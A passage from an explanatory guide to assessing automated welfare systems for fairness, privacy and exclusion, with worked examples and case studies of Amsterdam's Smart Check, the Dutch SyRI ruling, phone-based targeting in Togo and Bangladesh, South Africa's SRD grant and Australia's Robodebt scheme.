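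Suppose instead that the system is calibrated and sorts people into a high band, where 90% are entitled, and a low band, where 10% are. Group A, with 140 entitled people out of 200, must then have 150 people in the high band and 50 in the low band. Group B, with 100 entitled people out of 200, must have 100 in each. If the system refuses everyone in the low band, it refuses 5 of A's 140 entitled people and 10 of B's 100.

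When two groups have different rates of entitlement, equal selection rates cause errors even if the agency knows exactly who is entitled. For example, groups A and B might be the same size, with 140 entitled people in A and 100 in B. If the agency approves 120 people in each group, it has to refuse at least 20 entitled people in A and approve at least 20 people in B who are not entitled.

| Criterion the system meets | Approved, A and B | Entitled people refused, A and B | Refusals that are wrong, A and B |
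|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal error rates | 66% and 50% | 10% and 10% | 21% and 10% |
| Calibration | 75% and 50% | 4% and 10% | 10% and 10% |
| Equal selection rates, with perfect knowledge | 60% and 60% | 14% and 0% | 25% and 0% |

Better evidence can reduce several gaps between two groups at once, even when their underlying rates differ. A system that made no errors would have equal error rates and equally reliable decisions in both groups, and only its approval rates would differ. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far when it argues, in its analysis of an Amsterdam system, that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another if the underlying rates differ. An agency should look for better evidence before trading one group's errors against another's.

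### Who should choose

As long as the system makes errors, the agency has to decide which gap between groups matters most. For the invented agency, it is probably the gap in wrongful refusal rates, because a wrongful refusal takes money from someone who is entitled to it. Equal approval rates are a poor target for a benefit that the law grants to everyone who qualifies, but a difference in approval rates is a useful warning sign because the agency can calculate it without knowing who is entitled. For a system that selects claims for checks, the main harm is investigating someone who has done nothing wrong, so the agency might compare how often that happens in each group.

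Choosing the criterion is a political decision about who bears the errors, so a minister, an elected council or an official who answers to them should make it, not data scientists alone. They should hear from claimants first and decide before anyone sees the results, so that the agency can't pick the criterion its system happens to meet. In the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), computer scientist Elissa Redmiles gives a practical reason for involving claimants: such systems only work when people accept them.

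The assessment also needs lawyers, because a system can meet a statistical criterion and still be unlawful. The Netherlands has produced several guides to testing for discrimination since 2021, but according to TUe (2026), a report from Eindhoven's technical university, lawyers and data scientists are often still unsure how far the statistical methods overlap with the legal test.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

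Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud-detection model is unusually well documented. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, which caseworkers had been doing themselves. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. According to figures an official gave reporters, more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications, find errors in a higher proportion of those it investigated, and reduce bias.

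The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type of statistical model that lets people see how each input affects the score. Its 15 inputs included previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. If an application scored above 0.56, the model sent it for investigation.

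The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases had the label "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city admitted that its staff had applied the label subjectively.

Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged, out of the whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
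| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on three of the measures but better on the share of flags that were wrong. The measures conflict because, as the figures imply, city staff judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch. Part of that difference may be bias in the staff's judgements.

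The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

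The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those without one, and they did the reverse among the remaining cases. This weakened the link the model had learned between a migration background and a suspicious application, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

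However, the correction widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. It also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal rates for migrants as a whole could hide bias against subgroups such as migrant women.

*Researchworthiness*, the city's Algorithm Register entry written for the pilot, claimed that the model treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics and selected cases better than staff did. In internal tests, the model had been 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

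The live pilot ran in 2023, from April to July according to the city's register entry and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. When it flagged an application, an enforcement employee checked whether it deserved investigation, a colleague investigated if it did, and a third official decided the claim.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It led to more investigations, which were barely more likely to find a problem than those caseworkers had started. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the 0.56 threshold was too low, because problem cases were much more common in the training data than in real life. Raising the threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but the threshold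 does not easily explain why the bias reversed.

The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account of the final evaluation, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account of performance is better supported, because they published their code and aggregate data while the city's summary gives no figures. Their evidence is also limited, however, because data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records. Officials instead ran the journalists' tests and returned only totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

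Both accounts could be right about bias. Suppose 800 of the applicants were women and 800 were men, and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. That is about 22% more women than men, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. A pilot of this size could therefore show a worrying gap without establishing that the model caused it.

It is also unclear how well the city could compare the model with caseworkers during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the old process, which made a comparison impossible. To find out whether a model is better than its staff, a city needs to have both judge the same applications at the same time.

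In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. Some of the team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The city council later backed his decision. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, had called for the project to stop. Its objections had led the developers to drop age and other inputs, but it still considered the model disproportionate given that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The Council's concern is reasonable because, at that rate, a model that misclassified 5% of fraudulent applications and 5% of honest ones would be wrong in 63% of its flags. In 10,000 applications, it would correctly flag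 285 fraudulent ones and wrongly flag 485 honest ones.

Ending the pilot left the bias among caseworkers in place. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back to the caseworkers was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but postponed it several times.

### How the measurement goes wrong

An agency already has its past decisions to test against, but a high rate of agreement with them shows only that the system copies them well. If the invented agency's caseworkers had refused the same 1,820 entitled people in the smaller group, the test would count all 1,820 as correct refusals. The group would appear to have 12,180 entitled applicants and no wrongful refusals.

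Checks also miss errors in cases that officials do not review. Before the pilot, Amsterdam's experts reinvestigated only flagged applications, so they could not tell how many problem cases the model had missed. An agency that audits only its approvals, to prevent overpayment, could find all 1,500 wrongful approvals but none of the 3,500 wrongful refusals. Appeals also give a poor estimate of the error rate. If one in ten wrongly refused people appealed and won, the agency would count 350 errors and might report a rate of 0.5% instead of 5%.

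The bias gets worse if developers train the next model on the results of these checks, because that model learns to select the same kinds of claims. A random sample of all claims avoids this problem because it includes claims that a selection model, such as the UK's, would not pick. Even a random sample of applications leaves out people who never applied.

Measuring error rates in small groups requires larger samples. A random sample of 1,000 applications to the invented agency would include about 140 entitled people from the group of 14,000, of whom about 18 would have been wrongly refused. The group's true wrongful refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 19%, which is enough to show that it is worse off than the larger group but not by how much. If a group had only 700 entitled members, the sample would include about seven of them. Even if their true rate were 13%, there would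 be a 38% chance of finding no wrongful refusals.

Limited data can make a model less accurate for small groups, as well as making tests of its accuracy less reliable for them. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows mathematically that estimating a model from a limited sample can raise one group's errors much more than another's. When groups differ greatly, it proposes collecting data more evenly across them. An assessor can do the same when testing the model by drawing extra cases from small groups and weighting the results.

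Finally, a change in eligibility rules can make a system less accurate even if its decisions stay the same. Suppose that 30,000 of the invented agency's applicants did not qualify, a new law entitles 2,000 of them, and nobody updates the software. It still refuses 1,900 of those 2,000. Wrongful refusals rise from 3,500 to 5,400, or from 5% to 7.5% of eligible applicants, but the system still approves 68,000 applications a year. An agency that monitored only the approval rate would miss the increase.

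The agency should draw a new sample on a regular schedule and after every relevant rule change. Hilde Weerts, a researcher in Eindhoven, argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred, which makes tests on live decisions essential. *Applied and Filtered*, an independent audit of a public employment system, shows that outsiders can carry out such tests on a large scale. It covers five years of real decisions and compares groups at each stage of recruitment and over time.

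## How to assess privacy and exclusion

Error rates cover only decisions, so they leave out what the agency does with people's data to reach those decisions and omit entitled people who never receive one. A check against another database can cause both problems by intruding on applicants' privacy and turning entitled people away.

### Privacy questions for a benefits system

For each data source, the assessor should first identify the law that permits the agency to use it for this purpose. Consent is a weak substitute, since people who need benefits can't freely refuse.

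The assessor can then test whether the agency needs each field of data the system uses by asking which decisions would change without it. If the invented agency only has to know whether someone earns less than a limit, the tax office can answer yes or no without sharing a full earnings history. Intrusive data may not even show whether someone is legally eligible. According to Mark Gaffley's account on allAfrica, the automated check for South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant could treat any bank deposit as income, although the money might be a loan or belong to someone else.

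Linking records about the same person from different databases reveals more than any one database does, and each link is another chance to pick up a wrong or outdated record. If the invented agency checked five databases, and each independently held a wrong entry for 1% of entitled applicants, 4.9% of them (about 3,400 people) would have at least one wrong entry. Linked records can also expose people who never applied. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024) notes that phone records, which some poverty programmes use, include the numbers of both the caller and the person called.

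Reusing data for fraud detection needs its own legal basis and test of necessity, because people gave the data for another purpose. In a Dutch project that began in 2005, officials compared water companies' consumption figures with other records to check the living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. The data protection authority criticised the linkage.

People may also change their behaviour to stay out of the records. In Indonesia, formal employment fell by around 8% in the first year after the later rounds of a cash transfer. A Devpolicy commentary suggests that households near the eligibility threshold feared losing future help if they took jobs that made their income more visible to the government.

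Retention periods should depend on what the data are for. The agency has to keep the evidence behind a refusal for as long as the person can appeal, but it has little reason to keep data on people whom a fraud check has cleared. The assessor should also find out how long a flag stays on someone's file after investigators find nothing.

Finally, the assessor should check that each supplier contract limits the supplier's use of data to the agency's purposes, requires it to delete the data when the contract ends, and lets outside reviewers inspect the system. These terms matter more when the supplier collects the data itself. Recanati (2024), in *Automated Decision-Making in Government and the Risk to Democratic Norms*, describes how Cash Paymaster Services, a company that delivered benefits in South Africa, required claimants to register biometric information. The government eventually backed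 out of the contract because of concerns about the handling of personal data.

### The SyRI judgment

The court case over SyRI, the Dutch fraud-risk system, shows how a court weighs these questions against each other. Public bodies such as municipalities, benefit agencies and the tax authority could ask the social affairs minister to run a project, usually in one neighbourhood. A foundation joined their files, replaced names and identity numbers with codes, and ran a risk model that gave points for each indicator of possible fraud. The foundation then decoded the records of everyone who scored above a cut-off and sent them to government analysts, who decided which people to report as worth investigating.

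The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, debts, education and health insurance status. A risk report could stay in a register for two years. The authorities had no duty to tell people that a project had used their data or that a report on them existed.

The Hague District Court (2020) tested the law against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted much of the government's case. It agreed that fraud was a serious problem, with uncontested estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud, and that the government should use new technology against it. It also found the law's purpose specific enough and acknowledged safeguards such as the coded records and the limits on retention.

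The SyRI law failed because nobody outside the government could check whether the intrusion was proportionate. The government kept the model and its indicators secret so that people could not adjust their behaviour to them. It told the court that SyRI used a simple decision tree, but the court could not verify this. The secrecy also made it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report.

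The authorities had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts. The court did not consider this unlawful in itself, but it saw a risk that the system would make biased connections, for example with low income or a migration background. Because the indicators were secret, no one could tell whether the safeguards dealt with this risk of discrimination.

The other weakness was the amount of data the authorities could use. The court found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that was excluded. Each participating body judged whether its own files were necessary, but before a project began, no independent reviewer considered the effect of combining them. A national steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members came from bodies with an interest in fighting fraud.

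The government argued that individual projects did not need a data protection impact assessment because it had carried one out when it made the law. The court did not accept this. That assessment predated the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the government could not explain why it had not assessed each project when, as far as the court knew, there had been only five.

The court ruled that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants. Privacy First describes the decision as an order to stop profiling citizens through large-scale data analysis, but the judgment is narrower than that. The court left several matters open or decided them in the government's favour:

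- It did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under the GDPR, or whether SyRI breached any specific article of that regulation.
- It found a risk of discrimination, but did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone.
- It did not ban data linkage or risk profiles in general, and it left in place the separate provision that lets public bodies exchange data.
- It refused to order the government to publish the risk models or destroy the data.

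An agency may not have to publish its fraud indicators, because the court left room for other legal safeguards to make up for the secrecy. Independent experts who can inspect the model before each use and refuse permission would address the court's main objections, but an internal assessment that nobody outside the agency can verify would not.

### Where entitled people drop out

Exclusion can happen at any point between hearing about a benefit and receiving the money. The assessor should look for evidence at each stage.

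| Stage | Why an entitled person drops out | Where to find evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | They have not heard of the benefit or think they don't qualify | Household surveys |
| Device | They have no phone, internet access or digital skills | Surveys, broken down by area and sex |
| Identity check | They lack the right document or refuse to give biometric data | Document coverage, failed registrations |
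| Record match | A database holds an old entry or someone else's | Mismatches that staff check with the applicant |
| Decision | The system wrongly refuses them | Independent decisions on a sample |
| Appeal | They can't use the appeal process, for example because it is online-only | Appeals that people start, abandon and win |
| Payment | The agency approves them but the money does not arrive | Payment records |

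An error rate calculated from completed applications measures errors only in the record match and the decision, so it can fall when access gets worse. If a new online form made all 14,000 entitled people in the invented agency's smaller group give up, the agency's wrongful refusal rate would fall from 5% to 3%, because only the larger group would be left. Wrongful refusals would drop from 3,500 to 1,680, but 12,180 people who used to get the benefit would lose it.

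### Estimating the missing group

To count the people who never apply, the assessor needs a source that covers the whole population, and a household survey is usually the best one. The method has four steps:

1. Interview a random sample of the population, including people who have never contacted the agency.
2. Apply the benefit's rules to each person's answers to estimate how many people are entitled.
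3. Subtract the number of entitled people who applied, after removing repeat applications.
4. Ask the entitled people who did not apply how far they got and what stopped them.

Suppose one million adults live in the area the invented agency serves. In a survey of 5,000 of them, 450 (9%) meet the rules, which suggests that 90,000 people are entitled. Since 70,000 of those people applied, about 20,000 did not. Adding the 3,500 wrongful refusals, about 23,500 entitled people go without the benefit, at least until an appeal succeeds. That is 26% of everyone entitled, compared with an error rate of 5% on applications.

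The assessor should report this as a range. With a sample of 5,000, the number of entitled people could plausibly be from 82,000 to 98,000, so the missing group could be from 12,000 to 28,000. The reasons are even less certain, because only about 100 of the 450 would be people who had not applied. If 30 of those 100 had no device, the true share without one could be between 21% and 39%.

Survey respondents misremember their income, which matters most for those close to the eligibility limit. Household surveys miss people who are homeless, and phone surveys miss people without phones. As a check, the assessor can compare applications with census or tax data for each district. A poor district with few applications is a good place to send interviewers.

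### Togo: phone data and the people without phones

Togo's emergency cash programme, Novissi, shows why an assessment needs separate figures for a model's accuracy and a programme's reach. The government wanted to extend the programme to poor people in the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative units, but had no register of household incomes. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped to design the extension and then evaluated it in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022).

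They used satellite images to estimate which cantons were poorest. They then surveyed a sample of mobile subscribers by phone and trained a model to predict each subscriber's poverty from records of calls, texts, locations, data use and mobile payments. The programme had enough money for 29% of registrants, so the test was how many of the poorest 29% each method would select.

| Method in the rural programme | Share of the poorest 29% it selected |
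|---|---:|
| Phone data with machine learning | 47% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures, which are larger areas | 39% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 33% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 32% |
| Random choice | 30% |

The usual comparison of 47% with 33% leaves out the government's better geographic option, which reached 39%. Poverty was also estimated, because the phone survey did not record consumption. The researchers instead used a proxy means test, which predicts consumption from more easily observed facts such as a household's possessions. Their test captured about 48% of the variation in consumption.

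The results also help show whether the intrusive data was necessary. Spending on calls and texts reveals much less than a full phone record, but selecting people by it did little better than choosing at random, so the more intrusive data made a real difference in this case. That gain may not last. When the model or the phone data were about 18 months old, the share of selected people who were poor fell by 10–14%, which cancelled out most of the advantage over geographic targeting.

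These percentages apply only to mobile subscribers. In the 2018–2019 national survey, 15% of people lived in households without a phone, and 23% of rural households had none. People could borrow a phone to register, but they needed their own SIM card and a voter ID.

Aiken and colleagues estimated the losses at each stage. Their figures allow a rough calculation of what would happen to 100 poor registered voters in the eligible areas:

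| Stage | Share who pass | People left |
|---|---:|---:|
| Try to register | 40% | 40 |
| Succeed in registering | 72% | 29 |
| Have recent phone records for the model to use | 73% | 21 |
| Are selected by the model | 47% | 10 |

Even a perfect model would have reached only 21 of the 100, because the other 79 had already dropped out. The calculation assumes that poor people pass each stage as often as everyone else, which is probably too optimistic. Registration required basic reading and digital skills and took four attempts on average. The table has no separate row for phone ownership because people without access to a phone are counted among those who did not try.

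The early stages can also hide unequal treatment. The researchers checked the model for bias and found that it did not systematically exclude women by mistake more often than men. But the check covered only the 4,171 of 6,171 surveyed households that they could match to phone records. In rural areas, 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men, so the programme as a whole can reach fewer women even if the model treats male and female subscribers equally.

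### Bangladesh: when a survey finds more of the poor

The results were different in Bangladesh, where *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods in the same place. The programme gave about $300 each to 22,000 households in the Cox's Bazar district and aimed to reach the poorest 21%. The researchers recorded detailed consumption for 5,006 households and obtained phone records from all four mobile operators. They trained the models on three-quarters of the households, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

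The phone-based model found 32% of the poorest households, while a proxy means test based on a household survey found 52%. Meetings in which residents ranked their neighbours found 26%, and random choice would have found 21%. The survey-based result is probably a best case, because the researchers chose the most accurate version and were free to include questions that applicants could easily answer dishonestly.

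Only 4% of households had no phone, and they were no poorer on average than the others, so lack of a phone was not the main problem here. The 32% includes the effect of missing data because the researchers placed households that the model could not rank at the end of the queue. Togo's 47% does not include this effect, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Phone data can still be the better choice when a programme has little money to screen each household, because the savings from not interviewing everyone can outweigh the loss of accuracy. The researchers estimated that phone-based targeting would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) found that phone data in Afghanistan identified the poorest households nearly as accurately as survey measures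 of consumption and wealth. An agency therefore needs to test the method on its own population rather than rely on results from another country.

### South Africa: automation, income limits and the budget

The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, and the government estimated that 18.3 million people were in its target group. In April 2022, new regulations required people to apply online and in many cases made the result of the automated bank and database checks final. Gaffley reports that 16 million people benefited at the start and 5.6 million by 2022, and he attributes the fall to the new digital process.

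That process probably excluded many entitled people, but it is unlikely to explain the whole fall. The grant was already mainly digital when it had the most recipients, and the number recovered to 8.5 million in October 2024 while people still had to apply online, according to Daily Maverick's *High court declares SRD grant regulations unconstitutional* (2025). The article also reports more than 17 million applicants, so anyone using these figures should check whether the original 16 million counts recipients or applicants.

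SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) reports campaigners' estimate that about 14% of eligible people lack internet access. That is about 2.6 million of 18.3 million people, equal to a quarter of the reported fall of 10.4 million. Wrong database records and a confusing application could also have contributed to the fall, but so could changes to the rules and the budget.

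The income limit also excludes people who can't afford enough food. It is now R624 a month, while the official food poverty line is R855, according to Sowetan's *Why government is challenging ruling on ‘exclusionary’ SRD grant* (2026). Someone with R700 a month does not qualify. That refusal is correct under the rules, so better software would not change it. The Treasury also cut the 2024/25 budget from R36 billion to R33.6 billion, enough for about 8 million people.

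To separate these causes, an assessor could take a sample of people who lost the grant and verify their incomes:

- People under the old limit but over the new one lost it because of the rule change.
- People under the new limit whom the system refused because of a bank or database record lost it because of the automated checks.
- People under the new limit who stopped applying need an interview to find out whether the online form was the reason.

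In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria found the online-only process irrational and unlawful and declared the bank and database checks invalid. He ruled that income should mean money a person receives regularly, so one-off deposits would no longer count. He also found that the agency had acted unlawfully by failing to pay approved applicants, and told the government to plan increases in the grant and the income limit.

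Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026) reports that the judge found officials had stayed within budget by using procedural barriers to reduce uptake among people who qualified. He did not treat the exclusion as a technical mistake. An assessment of such a system should therefore include the budget. If there is money for 8 million people and many more qualify, the assessor should ask which part of the process will keep the rest out.

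The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. The Treasury argued that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. The judges questioned whether people who can't afford a phone should have to apply online, and whether the government's kiosks and other help were enough (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The campaigners told the court that the databases had a 33% error rate and that officials rejected 99% of appeals (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). These figures come from one side of an undecided case.

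### Collecting sensitive data to find exclusion

To measure exclusion among disabled people or an ethnic minority, an agency needs some information about disability or ethnicity, but a privacy assessment puts it under pressure to collect as little as possible. Excluding sensitive details from a system does not prevent bias, as Amsterdam's model showed.

An agency can reduce the conflict between protecting privacy and measuring exclusion by collecting sensitive data from only a sample of people and keeping it away from the people and software that decide claims. In Togo, the bias check used answers about ethnicity, religion and disability from a separate household survey, so the programme did not need to ask every applicant. The hypothetical agency could likewise interview a few thousand people instead of recording the ethnicity of all 100,000 applicants.

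Dividing the data between organisations adds protection. In Bangladesh, Aiken and colleagues obtained participants' consent and gave the phone companies code that turned each person's records into 1,578 statistics. Company staff joined these to a redacted version of the survey and placed the anonymised result on an isolated government server. This arrangement kept the raw phone records from the researchers and the full survey answers from the companies.

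Removing names is not enough to protect privacy. The Togo researchers replaced phone numbers with codes but warned that someone could still identify some of the people in such records. Statistics on small groups can also identify people. If a village has three disabled applicants, publishing their refusal rate could reveal individual decisions, so the agency should combine small areas before releasing results.

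Relying on voluntary answers also leaves gaps in the data. Only 35% of the phone numbers drawn for Togo's phone survey led to a completed interview, and the researchers had to weight the results to compensate. People who distrust the authorities may be the least willing to answer and the least likely to apply. An independent statistical office or a community organisation may persuade more of them to answer than the agency that decides their claims, especially if the law forbids the agency from using the answers to investigate anyone.

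## What a completed assessment can leave unexamined

An agency can carefully measure its system's accuracy, bias, privacy and exclusion, get good results, and still be unable to correct the system when it harms people. To correct an error, someone has to notice it and report it to a person with the power to change the system, and that person has to act. The measurements describe how the system behaved when it was tested, and a low error rate is no evidence that any of these steps will happen later.

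Suppose the invented agency publishes an assessment that reports its 5% wrongful refusal rate, and the minister finds the rate acceptable. Over the next year, 350 of the 3,500 wrongly refused people appeal and win. The agency pays them and changes nothing else. The other 3,150 go without the benefit, and next year's applicants face the same errors. If half of the wrongful refusals came from one badly coded rule, fixing that rule would prevent 1,750 a year, five times as many as the appeals corrected. Someone could find the rule from the evidence in the appeal files, but nobody at the agency has the job of looking for it.

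Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-documented case of an institution correcting individual results but keeping the method that produced them. The scheme began in 2015, three years before the AI Now Institute proposed algorithmic impact assessments, so any claim about what an assessment would have changed is a judgement.

### How Robodebt calculated debts

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated how the scheme began and why it lasted. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of its findings. The Department of Human Services ran the payments, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law behind them.

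For years, Human Services had compared recipients' declared income with tax office records. When the two differed, a compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact pay details. Officers did this for the roughly 20,000 files a year most likely to involve an overpayment. Robodebt was meant to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years with as little human involvement as possible. The government expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from the resulting debts.

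The law based each payment on what the person earned in that fortnight, but the tax office held one figure for a longer period, often the whole year. The system divided that figure evenly across the fortnights. This method, called income averaging, gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a benefit of $500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman has no income for 13 fortnights and claims the full benefit. She then works for 13 fortnights at $2,000 each and claims nothing, so she owes nothing. Averaging spreads her $26,000 across all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned $1,000 in each fortnight on benefit. On that basis, every payment was $450 too high and she would owe $5,850. With the 10% penalty that Robodebt could add, the false debt is $6,435.

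The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Officers had previously needed evidence that a debt existed, but now recipients had to prove that it did not, even for earnings up to five years old. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. Only about 40% of recipients made contact in the 2015 pilots, so officials could have predicted that the system would average most people's income. By 27 January 2017, it had done so for 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online scheme. Some of them had confirmed their annual earnings online without any warning that the system would average the figure.

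### Warnings that did not stop the scheme

Officials knew about both main defects before the scheme started. The Attorney-General's Department summarised the Commission's report in a document released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The summary describes a 2014 Human Services analysis in which just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts that staff calculated by hand. The figure does not show how large the differences were, but it should have been enough to prevent a launch without further testing.

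In the same year, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that the Commission found no evidence that Social Services passed this advice to Human Services at the time. Social Services' objections did reach Human Services in January 2015, and officials there responded by removing the references to averaging from the ministerial brief. The later proposal to Cabinet also omitted averaging, and stated that the government would not change how it assessed income.

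The public warnings began soon after the full launch in September 2016, when the department expanded from a limited release covering about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 letters a week. By January 2017, wrong debts were being widely reported in the media, and the Australian Council of Social Service had explained the problem with averaging in a letter to the minister. The Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned the scheme or changed it drastically at that point, but the scheme continued for almost three more years.

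During those years, people could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several tribunal members set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove what someone had earned. Human Services followed the tribunal's directions in each of these cases by obtaining other evidence, but it kept averaging everyone else's income. The law required the head of Social Services to apply government policy with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, and the two departments had agreed that Human Services would refer significant legal errors. Human Services generally neither appealed the decisions nor stopped averaging, either of which would have settled the matter.

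The lack of appeals also hid the problem. The tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions, and an appeal to the second tier would have made the cases public, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains. In The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the manager of the appeals branch says her 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 per person. The staff had other work, but they only needed a way to pick out the decisions that rejected a method the department was using on thousands of people.

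When the Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated, Social Services gave him a new in-house legal opinion that allowed averaging "as a last resort" but cited no legislation or case in support. When he pressed for earlier advice, the department also gave him the 2014 opinion, with an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. He decided not to question the scheme's legality, and reported in April 2017 that the scheme raised accurate debts based on the available information. Ministers then used his report to answer their critics. The report is the closest thing in this case to a completed and favourable assessment, and it probably helped the scheme last.

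In August 2018, a law firm advised Social Services in a draft that averaging employer-reported income in this way was not permissible. Nobody acted on the draft or had it finalised. The scheme ended only after two recipients went to the Federal Court in 2019. Human Services recalculated the first recipient, Masterton's, debt as zero, hoping to end her case without a ruling. The Solicitor-General then confirmed that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence, and the government settled the second case, Amato, with a court declaration to the same effect. On 19 November 2019, 15 months after the draft advice, the minister announced that the government would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

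### What an AIA would have caught

A standard AIA covers some of these failures much better than others. The table uses Canada's procedure as the standard.

| Failure | Would an AIA have raised it? | What could still have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No legal basis for averaging | Yes, because the team must consult lawyers from the concept stage | Lawyers did object, and officials rewrote the proposal |
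| Inaccurate debts | Yes, through testing before launch | Human Services already had the 95% figure |
| Recipients had to find old payslips and respond online | Probably, if the team consulted recipients | A team can explain why it did not consult them and carry on |
| Tribunal decisions did not change the method | Probably not, because an appeal process existed and worked in single cases | Nobody had to stop averaging when the tribunal rejected it |
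| The Ombudsman relied on the departments' account | No, because this happened outside the agency and after launch | The departments helped to shape his conclusions |
| Legal advice stayed in draft | No, because the advice came two years after the full launch | No rule set a deadline for acting on it |

Even the first two rows depend on Human Services agreeing that it needed an assessment. Canada's guide excludes straightforward calculations from assessment, and Human Services could have called averaging one, even though the software replaced the judgement of compliance officers.

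Officials already had the information about legal authority and accuracy, so the main benefit of an assessment on those points would have come from publishing it. A published form would have had to describe how the system calculated debts. Welfare lawyers could then have challenged averaging in 2015, before most of the letters went out. This assumes that officials would have completed the form honestly. The Commission found that one official had deliberately acted to mislead Cabinet about the proposal, and someone prepared to do that could also have given misleading answers on the form.

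Several of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme address the lower half of the table. Under them, Social Services would have three months to finalise draft legal advice or record a decision not to. Senior officials would be told of significant tribunal decisions, the tribunal's successor would publish those decisions, and agencies would have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman. All of these measures would help warnings reach the right people, but none would require those people to suspend a scheme while they checked whether a warning was correct. The closest recommendation is to pause debt collection during a dispute, which protects only the person who disputes the debt.

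### Why assessments tend to favour the institution

Robodebt involved unusual dishonesty, so it could be a poor guide to ordinary agencies, but three works from 2021 give reasons to expect weaker versions of the same problem even where everyone acts in good faith.

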